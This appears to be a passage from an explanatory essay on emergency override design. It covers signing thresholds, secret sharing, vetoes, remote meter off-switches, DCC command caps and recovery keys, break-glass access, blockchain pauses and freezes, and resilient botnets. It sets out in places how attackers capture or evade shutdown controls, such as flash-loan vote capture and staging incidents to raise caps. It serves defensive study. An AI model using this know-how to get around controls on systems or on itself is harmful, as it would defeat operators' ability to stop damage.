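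The designer also has to consider the deadline. A holder who is unreachable 5 per cent of the time when given a day to answer might be unreachable 30 per cent of the time when given a few minutes. At 30 per cent, a rule requiring three signatures would fail in about 16 per cent of emergencies, compared with 0.24 per cent for a rule requiring one.

### When one flaw defeats everyone

Thieves don't strike holders independently, as the table assumes. If all five use the same kind of device to store their keys, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may take every key at once. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance of this each year. The yearly chance of a wrongful stop becomes

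*0.001 + 0.999 · W(k)*

or about 5.0 per cent for one signature, 0.2 per cent for two, and 0.1 per cent for three, four or five. **No choice of *k* can bring it below 0.1 per cent.** Going from three signatures to four now barely reduces wrongful stops, yet it still raises missed stops from 0.12 to 2.3 per cent.

The shared flaw hardly changes which *k* is best, because it adds almost the same amount to every row. To reduce the risk further, the designer has to make the holders less alike, for example by giving them devices from different manufacturers and choosing people from different employers. Weapon designers gave their two stronglinks different patterns for the same reason. The 0.1 per cent is only an assumption, and designers have much less evidence for such a figure than plant engineers, who can test their sensors every year.

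The chance of a missed stop also can't be reduced below a certain level. If the holders all rely on one telephone network, its failure can cut them all off. During the CrowdStrike outage, some of the recovery keys were on servers that had also crashed.

People can share a flaw even when their equipment doesn't. If a check misses an error one time in ten, it is tempting to conclude that five checks will miss it only once in 100,000. In 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto an aircraft, which flew to Louisiana. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how all five checks failed:

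- The handlers in the storage area worked from an out-of-date schedule.
- The ground crew moved the missiles without waiting for the inspection to finish.
- The crew didn't look through the glass portholes to see whether the warheads were real.
- Nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers that the driver called in.
- The navigator didn't look at the wing carrying the live missiles.

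The warheads were missing for 36 hours. The airmen had replaced the official procedures with an informal checklist, and people tend to take less care when they expect somebody else to check. Five executives could likewise approve a stop order without reading it if each assumes that another has.

### Splitting a key

A machine can enforce a k-of-n rule by storing every holder's public key and counting the valid signatures on an order. If the lock accepts only one secret code, the holders need a way to share that code. Giving two people half each works poorly, because either half makes the whole code much easier to guess, and losing one half makes the code unusable.

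George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a better method, called secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of five people should be able to recover it. Somebody draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

*y = 7 + 3x*

and gives each person one point on it. The holder at *x* = 2 gets 13, and the holder at *x* = 5 gets 22. Together they can see that the line rises by 9 over 3 steps, follow it back to *x* = 0 and find 7. One of them alone has a single point, and a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, the designer uses a parabola, and in general a curve whose highest power of *x* is *k* − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, so that anyone with fewer than *k* shares learns nothing at all about the secret.

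The geometry can give some people more weight than others. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a case in which, after the Prime Minister's assassination, Britain wants any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals to be able to arm a weapon. The code is a point on an axis. Each minister gets a point on a line through that point, and each general gets a point on a plane containing the line. Two ministers can work out the line, and three generals, or two generals and a minister, can work out the plane. Either group can then find the code where the line or plane crosses the axis.

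A good scheme can still fail if the wrong people get the shares. If a commander dies, for instance, his deputy must not end up with two shares. Combining the shares is also risky, because whoever controls the computer that does it can copy the complete key. Threshold signatures avoid this risk because each holder uses his share to compute part of a signature, and a computer combines the parts into a valid signature without assembling the private key.

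### What a veto changes

Any rule that requires everyone's agreement gives each person a veto. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. All three senior officers on board had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

A veto worked there because firing by mistake would have been far worse than failing to fire. When the order is to stop a machine, a veto makes missed stops more likely. Suppose any two of the five key holders can order a stop, but a sixth person, no more reliable than the others, must also consent. Wrongful stops fall from 0.098 to about 0.001 per cent a year, the same as if three of five had to agree. But the sixth person is unreachable 5 per cent of the time, so missed stops rise to 5 per cent, about 40 times as many as under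 the three-of-five rule.

The designer can instead treat silence as consent, as the cockpit door does when nobody answers the emergency code. An unreachable veto holder then can't block a stop, but a captured or malicious one still can, as the co-pilot of flight 9525 could keep the door locked. If the chance of capture is 1 per cent, the chance of a missed stop is also 1 per cent, about eight times the figure for a three-of-five rule. An attacker can also get past the veto by cutting the veto holder's telephone line and waiting for the time limit to pass.

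On these numbers, requiring a third signature is better than either kind of veto. A veto makes more sense when its holder knows something that the others don't, or would suffer most from a wrongful stop. It may also be necessary to get rivals to share a switch.

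## How can the damage be limited if an override is captured?

Designers can limit the damage from a captured override by building it to work slowly or on only a few devices at a time, and by keeping a separate way to undo what it did. These limits also hinder legitimate use. For example, a cap that protects millions of homes from an attacker may also slow the company trying to reconnect them.

Smart electricity meters are a good example because researchers studied the danger while countries were still installing them. In *Who controls the off switch?*, Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Shailendra Fuloria consider what would happen if somebody captured the remote off switch that energy companies were about to put in hundreds of millions of homes.

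### An attack on the meters

Energy companies want the off switch mainly to deal with unpaid bills. In Europe they generally can't cut off customers who don't pay, but they can move them to prepayment meters, which supply only the electricity they have already bought. This took a court order and a home visit with older meters, sometimes with a risk of violence, but a company can switch a smart meter to prepayment by sending a command. A government could also use the off switch to share out power cuts during a shortage.

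In Anderson's scenario, an attacker takes over the control centre and orders every meter to cut the supply. He then sends a second command that replaces the meters' cryptographic keys with ones that only he knows, or that nobody knows. The meters now reject the company's order to switch back on, so the company cannot repair them remotely, as was the case with many of Viasat's modems.

If tens of millions of homes lost power because their meters were dead, electricians and householders would connect cables across the meters, and some householders would die from electric shocks. Other people would die of cold or because their medical equipment stopped. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Smart meter security*, expect that a government would have to let any competent person short-circuit a dead meter, and that contractors might then spend a year or more visiting every house. They estimate that replacing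 100 million European meters would cost perhaps $20 billion and take five years.

These are estimates for an imagined attack, but long power cuts have happened for other reasons. When the business district of Auckland, New Zealand, lost power for six weeks, 60,000 of its 74,000 employees had to work from home or other offices. The attacker might be a foreign state, a terrorist group or an environmental activist. A criminal could switch off a small number of meters and demand a ransom for not switching off the rest.

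### Why not give every household an "on" switch?

If every meter had a button that always restored the supply, the attack would fail within minutes. Anderson rejects the idea because it would allow theft. Customers who had stopped paying could also press the button, and the company installed the switch so that it could cut them off.

Customers in Soweto, South Africa, had something close to such a button by accident. Their prepayment meters had been designed in Britain, and nobody had tested them at low voltage. When the supply fell to between 160 and 180 volts, the meters set themselves to maximum credit. Anderson and Fuloria report that customers discovered this and began throwing chains over the 11,000-volt lines to lower the voltage. The utility had to replace 55,000 meters.

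An override that releases only a limited amount works better. Many prepayment electricity meters hold a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which customers can release by pressing a red button when their credit runs out. A household that uses 10 kWh a day would get two days of electricity. At the British daytime price Anderson gives, 11p per kWh, the company is lending £2.20, so it can afford to let anyone press the button without giving a reason.

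A two-day reserve would run out long before a year of home visits was over, so it helps only if somebody can restore the meters quickly by other means. The reserve also has to survive the attack. A typical meter has a sealed measuring unit that nobody can reprogram and a second unit that holds the keys and accepts new software. If software in the second unit controls the reserve, an attacker who can send updates can remove the reserve. Putting it in the sealed unit would protect it, but then the company could not fix a mistake like the one in Soweto without visiting every home.

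### Fourteen days' notice

Anderson also suggests that a meter should notify the customer of a planned switch to prepayment, then wait, say, fourteen days before making the switch. An attacker who tried to use prepayment to cut off a country would reveal the attack, because millions of puzzled customers would see the notice long before they lost power. The drawback is that the company would have to supply each real defaulter for another fortnight.

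The wait is useful only if the company can still cancel the order. If the attacker can replace the meter's keys immediately, he can lock the company out on the first day and wait out the fortnight. So key changes would need a delay too, and so would software updates, since new software could remove the delay. These delays would hold up urgent repairs.

Grid operators can't give fourteen days' notice of a sudden shortage. Anderson therefore expects meters to have other switch-off commands for emergencies, which an attacker would use instead. The attacker could also set the price so high that prepaying customers ran out of credit. A delay has to cover every command that can leave a home without power.

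### Raising the price instead of cutting the supply

Companies would have less need for the emergency commands if they handled shortages through prices. Anderson expected many households to buy batteries, and companies to offer them cheaper electricity in return for using less when supplies were short. In his example, the company raises the price at 13 Acacia Avenue at 8 p.m. from 15p to 150p per kWh for two hours instead of cutting off the supply, and the house switches to its battery.

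If the battery is flat, the house can still buy power from the grid. A household that used one kilowatt throughout the two hours would pay £3 instead of 30p. An attacker who sent the same signal to everyone would cause many wrong bills, but the company could refund the overcharges.

In a real shortage, though, a higher price may not reduce demand enough, and the operator would still have to cut some customers off. Prepaying customers would also need protection against an absurd price that used up their credit. Anderson proposes a restricted language for describing tariffs, to limit the damage an error or an attacker could do. A maximum price built into the meter would serve the same purpose. Even a modest false signal could cause trouble if it made millions of batteries switch over at once.

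### Letting another company take over

Suppose an attacker has stolen the signing key of an energy company with four million customers. Anderson first considers building the public keys of all six large British suppliers into every meter. The affected customers could then register with another supplier, which would send their meters a signed message taking control. A company whose key was stolen would lose customers, so it would have a good reason to guard the key.

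But a thief who stole any one of the six keys could now take over every meter in the country. Anderson proposes requiring two companies, or one company and the regulator, to agree to a takeover. Weapon designers use the same kind of shared control, although here the partners are trying to turn something back on.

A fixed list of six keys would also shut new companies out of the market, so somebody has to be able to approve new ones. Any three existing companies could do this together, but they would have little reason to approve a competitor quickly. The regulator or the meter's manufacturer could do it alone, but then a thief who stole that approver's key could approve a fake company.

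Anderson thinks using different systems offers some protection. Britain had three main lines of electricity meter and six large suppliers, so it could have had eighteen different systems. If each served an equal share of 30 million homes, a flaw confined to one system would affect about 1.7 million of them. But someone would have to test and maintain all eighteen, and a flaw in a part they all shared would still affect every home.

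### A daily cap

Anderson suggests that the regulator could keep her key inside equipment that normally allows only a few thousand meter takeovers a day. Suppose the cap is 5,000 and an attacker has to take over each meter before he can switch it off. If the regulator notices the attack after three days, the attacker has reached at most 15,000 of 30 million homes, or one in 2,000. With a cap of *c* meters a day and *d* days before anyone notices, he can reach at most *c · d* meters.

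The cap also slows a rescue. If the four million customers of the company that lost its key have to move to other suppliers at 5,000 a day, the last will wait 800 days.

| Takeovers allowed per day | Homes reached in a three-day attack | Time to move 4 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 800 days |
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 80 days |
| 500,000 | 1.5 million | 8 days |

No row is satisfactory. A regulator could keep the cap low in normal times and raise it during a rescue. But an attacker would try to get it raised too, so the regulator would need to protect the power to change the cap as carefully as the key.

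A cap on takeovers also doesn't stop a thief who has the energy company's own key, because he already controls that company's meters. Switch-off commands would need a separate cap, which would slow a justified stop. For example, switching off 5,000 homes that each draw one kilowatt saves five megawatts, which would hardly help a country short of electricity.

The equipment that enforces a cap has to be central, because a single meter can't detect how many others have received the same command. Anyone who controls that equipment can ignore the cap. A patient attacker can also stay below it, or use the whole allowance on one town.

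### A backup key in a vault

To get the meters back, the rightful operator needs a key that the attacker doesn't have. Anderson takes the idea from Microsoft, which built two public keys into Windows for checking software updates and kept the second one's private key offline in a vault. If a thief steals the first private key, Microsoft can use the second to override it.

Anderson suggests that each manufacturer put its own public key and a backup public key in every meter, with a different backup for each country. If a key were stolen, the holder of the backup's private key would use it to approve the energy companies' keys that were still safe, and later a new key for the manufacturer. That private key might stay in a bank vault until the energy regulator persuaded a court to release it.

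The backup key can be kept offline, where it is harder to steal, because ordinary business doesn't require it. But the homes stay without power while the court sits and someone retrieves the key from the vault. The meters must also refuse any command signed only with the ordinary key if it would change the backup key. Otherwise the attacker in Anderson's scenario would replace both keys.

A new key doesn't solve every problem. If the attacker has already installed software that ignores signed orders, the backup key is useless. If he is an activist who took a job at the energy company, he may still be working there after the company changes its keys. An attacker might also do damage without any key. A gas meter has to run for 15 years on one AA battery, and its slow processor might need a minute for a single public-key operation. An attacker could drain the battery by making the meter perform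 thousands of them.

### What Britain built

Britain routes commands to its smart meters through a central body, the Data Communications Company. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* reports that the government invited GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, to help design several layers of security so that nobody could disconnect all the meters at once. The article also reports a warning that a rogue programmer at a metering company could insert code to turn off every meter a year later.

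One of the resulting layers caps the number of commands. Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, part of the industry's rulebook, each energy company tells the DCC how many commands of each type it expects to send in a given period. If the company exceeds the limit, the DCC quarantines the extra commands and alerts the company, which has to say whether to release or delete each one. The DCC acts on the answer within 24 hours. If no answer comes within 120 hours, the DCC archives the commands and later deletes them, whereas the cockpit door opens when nobody answers.

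For commands that the rulebook classes as critical, the limit is zero a day unless the company has set a different one. Until June 2023, a company that had set no limit could send any number of critical commands, according to Smart DCC's *Anomaly Detection Threshold (ADT) June 2023 Release user guidelines* (2023).

An intruder at an energy company will want to raise its limit before attacking. This requires submitting a file signed with a second key, which the DCC can take up to 72 hours to process, or 24 if given a convincing reason for urgency. If the new figures don't fit the DCC's guidance, its staff phone a senior person at the company to confirm them, so the intruder may also have to deceive or bribe that person.

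The protection still depends on the limits that companies choose. The sample lines in the DCC's guide allow 999,999 commands a day, presumably as a placeholder, but a company that copied them would have almost no cap. The DCC also sets its own limits. According to Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*, these cover the total number of commands sent by all users together, as well as values inside a command that are too high or too low, which might catch an absurd price. Since the DCC enforces all these limits, they would do little against someone who had taken over the DCC, which is how Anderson's scenario begins.

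Britain also has two backup keys, the recovery key and the contingency key, which can be used only if a committee authorises it. Smart Energy Code Company's *SMKI Recovery Key Guidance* (2021) requires the committee to consider, among other things, the safety and continuity of people's supply, the cost of replacing meters if it does nothing, and the risk that using a backup key will make a later theft more likely. The committee should meet on the day it hears of the problem or as soon as practicable, and it may act on unverified information if waiting would make matters worse.

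No single person can operate the recovery system. Smart Energy Code Company's *Key Custodian Nominations* (2019) explains that employees of different companies hold shares of the keys, and that several of them must be present for a recovery. They travel to South Wales about once a year for key ceremonies. The notice was an appeal for volunteers, because some holders had retired or changed jobs. A backup that nobody uses can lose key holders this way without anyone noticing, and the committee has committed to at least one exercise a year.

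Recovery also requires the company whose key was stolen to supply a list of every affected meter and where in its memory the compromised key is stored. According to the guidance, the meters can't be recovered without this information. An attacker who destroyed the list and its copies could therefore prevent recovery without tampering with the keys.

The caps and the backup keys turned out to conflict. Smart Energy Code Company's *DP265 Modification Report* notes that a recovery may require more commands than the limits allow, in which case the DCC would quarantine the recovery commands. Smart Energy Code Company's *MP265 ‘Implementing ADT changes in response to a Security Incident’* contains draft rules that would let the industry's security committee authorise a temporary change. That would remove the obstacle, but a skilled attacker might then stage a small incident, hoping the committee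 would raise the limits before a larger attack.

### When the rescuer has no key

Britain can choose its rescuers in advance and summon them to South Wales, but a hospital can't do that for a stranger who collapses in the street with a defibrillator implanted in his chest. The device gives the heart an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Emergency doctors who have never seen the patient before may need to read its settings or stop unnecessary shocks while he is unconscious.

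Doctors adjust such implants by radio with a machine called a programmer. An implant that accepts commands from any programmer will also accept them from an attacker who has one or can imitate its signals. If the implant requires its secret key, a doctor without the key is locked out, as the captain of flight 9525 was. The patient could carry the key on a card or bracelet but might lose it. The manufacturer could put one master key in every hospital's programmer, but a thief who extracted it from one machine could then command every implant.

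Another approach is to **trust anyone who is close enough to touch the patient**. This lets an emergency room doctor use the override without any preparation and shuts out remote attackers. Even an attacker who travels to his victim can harm only the people he can reach, so nobody can stop ten thousand implants with one order. Many implanted defibrillators already have such an override. They stop giving shocks while a doctor holds a strong magnet against the chest, and start again when he takes it away.

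For radio commands, the implant needs some way to tell how close the sender is. It could listen only for weak signals, but an attacker with a powerful transmitter could make himself seem near. Timing is harder to fake. The implant sends an unpredictable number and measures how long the reply takes. Radio waves need about 3.3 nanoseconds to travel a metre, so a reply from *r* metres away can't arrive sooner than

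*2r / c*

where *c* is the speed of light. That is about 6.7 nanoseconds at one metre and 67 at ten. An attacker can delay his reply to seem farther away, but he can't make it arrive early if he has to see the number first. The clock must be very precise, however, because an error of ten nanoseconds shifts the estimated distance by 1.5 metres, and a small implant has little battery power to spend on such measurements.

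Requiring nearness does not protect the patient from a violent partner or a malicious visitor at the bedside. Such a person could hurt the patient in other ways, but interfering with an implant might leave less evidence. The rule also delays some justified stops. If a manufacturer discovers a dangerous fault, it can't correct the implants remotely, so every patient has to come to a clinic. VDL's buses had the same drawback.

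### Open now, justify later

Hospitals have a similar problem with medical records. A nurse may normally open only the records of patients on her own ward, but in an emergency she might need another patient's, and waiting for permission could kill that patient. With **break-glass access**, named after the glass over a fire alarm, she states a reason and the record opens at once. The system logs her name, the time and the reason, and somebody reviews the entry later.

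Break-glass access is the reverse of the DCC's quarantine, which holds an unusual command until someone has justified it. The better choice depends on whether wrongly blocking an action does more harm than wrongly allowing it. A doctor who can't see that a patient is allergic to a drug may give him a fatal dose, whereas a colleague who reads the record out of curiosity violates the patient's privacy but doesn't endanger his life. The 20 kWh reserve in a prepayment meter also follows the break-glass principle, since the customer takes the electricity first and pays for it later.

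The review works only while exceptions are rare. If a hospital has ten a day, one person can look into all of them. Suppose instead that it has 1,000, and that the reviewer can check 20 chosen at random. Someone who looks up one neighbour's record then has a 2 per cent chance of being checked. If she does it 50 times, the chance that the reviewer picks at least one of her entries is

*1 − 0.98^50*

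or about 64 per cent. The reviewer will probably come across a habitual snoop, but will usually miss a person who looks once. He must also recognise the entry as improper, which is difficult if most of the honest entries around it give the same hurried reason.

Exceptions can become routine even when everyone is honest. Patients move between wards, staff cover for one another, and specialists advise on people who are not formally their patients. If the ordinary rules don't allow for this, employees have to break the glass to do their normal work, and they soon stop treating it as a serious step. Stricter warnings won't help much, because the staff still need the records. The hospital has to widen the ordinary permissions to match the work. More people can then read more records without giving a reason, but the remaining exceptions are few enough to investigate.

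Even a perfect review happens after the reader has seen the record, so the hospital can discipline her but can't undo the disclosure. The threat of discipline may deter an employee who wants to keep her job, but it won't deter an outsider who has stolen her password, because the log will show her name instead of his.

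## What happens when a system is built so that nobody can stop it?

If nobody can stop a system, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can keep exploiting it until there is nothing left to take. Some designers of blockchain applications accept this risk because nobody can steal or misuse an override that doesn't exist. When large sums were at stake, though, people often found another way to intervene. Criminals also make their networks of infected computers hard to stop, so the people fighting these networks have had to look for weaknesses in their design.

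### Contracts without an administrator

A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers. Some of these computers, called validators, decide which new transactions to add. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out. Because the validators run the code, its author can't stop it by unplugging a server. Unless the author included a way to change or stop the contract, it keeps running as written, even if the code has mistakes.

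The most powerful override is an administrator key that lets its holder rewrite the contract. A thief with that key can usually take all the money, so some designers leave it out and others grant narrower powers. A pause function blocks withdrawals or trades, so a thief with its key can lock up users' money but can't take it. A time delay holds any code change for a day or more, which gives users who object a chance to withdraw. An emergency shutdown closes the application for good and returns what is left to its users.

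Designers have run into trouble both with and without emergency overrides. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, report that the lending application Euler had no immediate override when a thief drained $197 million from it in March 2023. Its developers had to negotiate with the thief to get money back. MakerDAO, which issues a digital coin, had an emergency shutdown but later abandoned it. Elem and Talmon attribute this to the risk that somebody would trigger it maliciously and to the enormous work of unwinding everyone's positions.

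In October 2024, thieves stole about $50 million from another lender, Radiant Capital. They had captured one set of keys by compromising the devices that developers used to sign orders, and they began the theft at 15:46 UTC. A council limited the damage by using a different override to pause Radiant on three blockchains by 17:40, and it had removed the compromised keys by 22:10.

Elem and Talmon include in their comparison a cost that an override imposes even if nobody ever uses it, because users trust the application less. Suppose that an attack of type *h* has probability *P(h)* and drains money at a rate *D(h)*. Override *m* takes time *T(m)* to contain the attack, and using it disrupts honest users at a cost *B(m)*. If *C(m)* is the standing cost in lost trust, the expected cost is

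*C(m) + Σ P(h) · (T(m) · D(h) + B(m))*

Suppose one type of attack has a 4 per cent chance of happening each year and drains $1 million a minute. A lone key holder stops it in 30 minutes and a committee in 90, and both cause the same disruption. The committee's slower response costs an extra $60 million in an attack, or $2.4 million a year on average. The committee is still the better choice if relying on one person would cost the application more than $2.4 million a year in lost trust.

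The standing cost is the hardest part to measure. Elem and Talmon used a program to score the tone of 271 online posts about interventions. The average was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is close to neutral. They take this as support for their model, but a post's tone doesn't show how much money its writer would withdraw. They also caution that designers should use such costs to structure their thinking and not expect to estimate them with much confidence.

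### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Beanstalk issued a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar. Users could change its code by voting, and their voting power depended on how much they had deposited. The security firm Halborn explains that Beanstalk also had an emergency function, emergencyCommit, that bypassed the standard process. It could put a proposal into effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

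In April 2022 an attacker submitted proposals to send most of Beanstalk's money to himself and some to a Ukraine donation address. A day later he took out a flash loan, which a smart contract grants without collateral on condition that the borrower repays it within the same transaction. If he doesn't, the blockchain cancels the transaction, so the lender risks almost nothing. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, according to PostQuantum, and converted it into about 70 per cent of the votes. He could then approve his own proposal, collect the money and repay the loan. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and his profit at $76 million.

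The two-thirds rule was meant to ensure broad agreement, but the attacker could rent the votes for a few seconds. The 24-hour wait didn't help because it came before the vote. Users could see only a proposal that lacked the support it needed, and it took effect as soon as it had that support. Counting only votes held before the proposal appeared would have blocked the attack. A delay after the vote would at least have given users time to react, as Anderson's fourteen days' notice would for electricity customers.

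Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, blamed a governance flaw that left the project open to flash loans, and said the code in use differed from the code it had checked. The developers disputed that account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Elem and Talmon record that key holders shut Beanstalk down in the same month. By then the money was gone, and the project was offering the thief a bounty for returning 90 per cent of it (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*).

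### Balancer's expired pauses

Balancer is an exchange where some users put coins into shared pools and others trade against them. For certain pools in its second version, the designers compromised between having a pause function and having none. The team could pause a pool only during a fixed period after its creation, and nobody could pause it after that.

For some trades, the code in these pools rounded numbers down when it should have rounded them up. This hardly matters in a full pool, where 9,999.9 might become 9,999, but in a nearly empty pool 9.9 might become 9, an error of about 9 per cent. According to the news site ForkLog's summary of Balancer's own report, liquidity could fall below a critical minimum, and the errors accumulated over many trades. On 3 November 2025 attackers used the flaw to drain more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer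 hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

The team could still pause the newer v6 pools. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that emergency controls run by the monitoring company Hypernative had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, every v6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. The period in which the team could pause the older v5 pools had expired, so the attacker could continue from one pool to the next. BlockSec, another security firm, adds that copycats were able to join in because nobody could halt these pools.

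This is unusually good evidence for a pause function, because pools with the same flaw came under attack on the same day and had the same team defending them. But it doesn't show how much money the pause saved. The v5 pools may have held more money, or the attacker may have started with them. Elem and Talmon cite Balancer's report that $94.8 million was stolen and $45.7 million was recovered or protected, but some of the $45.7 million may have come from other rescues. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), from a firm that had audited earlier Balancer code, put the losses above $120 million.

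As long as the team can pause a pool, users have to trust the team not to trap their money. A fixed expiry date does end that dependence, without requiring the team to give up its power voluntarily. Elem and Talmon recommend letting the power expire only after the code has met certain conditions, such as a mathematical proof that it is correct or a long period in which paid bug hunters find nothing serious. The bug-hunting condition might not have saved the v5 pools, which had been running for years, but a proof that covered the rounding might have.

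Other people did intervene after the pools themselves were beyond stopping:

- Berachain's validators halted their entire blockchain, where an exchange based on Balancer's code had about $12 million of users' money exposed, according to Bankless.
- Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours. He had signed a permission that let another address collect the coins, so 78.5 per cent of the money was still lost.
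- StakeWise, which had issued some of the stolen coins, cancelled them and created replacements. This recovered $20.7 million, and the team then began a vote to give up the power to do it again.
- Gnosis Chain stopped major coins from leaving. The next month its community changed the blockchain's rules to recover $9.4 million.

Even if nobody can pause a pool, validators may be able to halt the blockchain it runs on, and the pool may hold coins that their issuer can cancel. Users who choose such a pool to avoid human discretion need to check the blockchain and the coins too.

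### The freeze on Sui

On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and moved some $63 million of it to Ethereum, another blockchain. Sui's validators froze most of the rest, about $162 million, by refusing to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with about two-thirds of the stake, the money that gives them their voting weight, so a group with just over a third can block one.

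Cetus then asked the validators to approve a software change that would move the frozen money without the thief's signature. The vote ended on 29 May with 90.9 per cent of the stake in favour. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six keys, held by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm.

Supporters told Crypto Valley Journal that the freeze was a rare protective measure, not censorship, and that Sui's validators remained decentralised. Some compared the freeze to Ethereum's response in 2016, when a thief took coins worth $79 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Most of the Ethereum community adopted a changed version of the blockchain that returned the money. Those who objected kept the original running as Ethereum Classic.

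Critics replied that if validators and a foundation can block one person's transactions, they can block anyone's. David Rodriguez of Blockworks Advisory called the freeze "a slippery slope" in Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*. The article also questions how free the validators were to refuse. It argues that a strong hint from the foundation could amount to a threat, because each validator needs a bond of 30 million SUI coins, worth about $114 million at the time.

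The vote is only a partial answer to this charge. The foundation abstained, which Elem and Talmon think helped the decision's legitimacy. But validators voted only on whether to return the money, after it had already been frozen. A "no" vote would have left the victims' money locked up or let the thief have it, so it is unsurprising that few chose it. Still, Cetus users recovered most of what they had lost, and they would probably have recovered much less on a blockchain where nobody could intervene.

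Other blockchains could do the same. Elem and Talmon cite a survey by the exchange Bybit that found that 16 of 166 blockchains had active freezing functions and that 19 more could add one with small changes. VeChain, which Bybit said had a hidden freezing function, objected that its community had authorised the blocklist by a vote in 2019.

A larger freeze followed in January 2026, when Tether, the issuer of a coin tied to the dollar, blocked $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze to date. Tether could act without a vote, and it was not repairing damage from a software flaw. Blockworks had reported concern that regulators might compel such freezes once they were possible. Supporters of sanctions may welcome the Tether freeze, but it shows that a power users accept as protection against thieves can be used for other purposes.

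### Keys, committees and votes

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an override could in principle have helped in 601 of them, which caused $9.6 billion in losses. Someone used an override in 130 incidents, and Elem and Talmon checked 52 interventions in detail. Their success score appears to be the average share of the money saved, since the score for Cetus, 73 per cent, is close to the share that validators froze.

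| Who could order the intervention | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed group of key holders | 38 | 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Appointed committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Community vote | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

The last column does not show that votes work best. In the Cetus case, for example, validators had frozen the money a week before the vote ended. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the five cases are a small, mixed group, mostly recoveries. They prefer committees, but nine cases are too few to show that committees save more than key holders do, especially since key holders may face the fastest attacks.

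Narrow interventions, such as freezing one account or switching off one feature, did about as well as pausing a whole application or blockchain. The narrow measures saved 43.5 per cent on average, and the broad ones saved 40.4 per cent. This weakens the argument for giving anyone the power to halt everything. It doesn't prove that a narrow freeze would have worked in the other cases, because people may have chosen narrow measures when the problem was easier to isolate.

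Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 per cent of the losses, so an override's performance in the largest thefts matters far more than its average performance. Elem and Talmon also claim that the losses follow a power law, a pattern in which a few extreme cases dominate the total. They cite a test result of *p* < 0.001 as confirmation, but in the usual form of that test, such a low value is evidence against the fit.

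### A legal duty to include a stop

European Union law already requires some smart contracts to resist attackers and to have a way to stop. Article 36 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, so it would not normally apply to an exchange like Balancer. The contracts it covers must "withstand manipulation by third parties" and have a mechanism to "terminate the continued execution of transactions". The law firm Taylor Wessing lists further requirements, including access controls, an archive of the transactions and code, and consistency with the data-sharing agreement.

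The European Commission has proposed deleting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 29 May 2026, keeps the deletion. It argues that requiring a safe way to stop may be incompatible with public blockchains "built on immutable ledgers", and that undefined terms such as "robustness" leave companies unsure how to comply.

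The complaint about undefined terms is fair, but the one about immutable ledgers is overstated. A contract can include a function that makes it refuse future transactions while leaving past records unchanged. Balancer's team paused its v6 pools on public blockchains this way. The duty in Article 36 does conflict with a contract that has no key holder and no vote, because somebody has to be able to give the order to stop, and the article doesn't specify who.

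**The Digital Omnibus is still a proposal and has not repealed Article 36.** The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on 24 November that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. A separate Digital Omnibus on AI became law in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that it amends the AI Act and two other regulations, but not the Data Act.

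### Botnets without a centre

A botnet is a group of malware-infected computers that a criminal controls, usually without their owners' knowledge. In a simple botnet, every machine takes orders from a central server, so police can cut off the orders by seizing the server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine instead keeps a list of other infected machines and gets orders and updates from them.

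Suppose that each machine has a list of 50 others chosen at random, and that police manage to disconnect 90 per cent of the network. The chance that a surviving machine has lost all 50 contacts is

*0.9^50*

or about 0.5 per cent. Nearly all the survivors can still reach somebody, and the criminal can pass new orders through them. Removing most of the copies isn't enough, which is also a problem for anyone trying to recall an AI model that people have already downloaded.

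GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking passwords, had infected an estimated 500,000 to 1 million computers by 2014. Its machines checked signatures on their orders, so investigators without the criminals' private key couldn't send a command to stop. But the machines checked the lists of contacts they exchanged less strictly. In an operation the FBI announced that June, investigators filled those lists with false addresses, so that infected machines could no longer reach one another and connected to servers the investigators controlled. They also took over the web addresses the malware used as a backup. The malware stayed on the computers, and the owners still had to remove it.

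### WannaCry's accidental kill switch

In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, and it disrupted many British hospitals. It copied itself from machine to machine through a flaw in Windows and needed no commands from a server, so seizing a server would not have stopped it.

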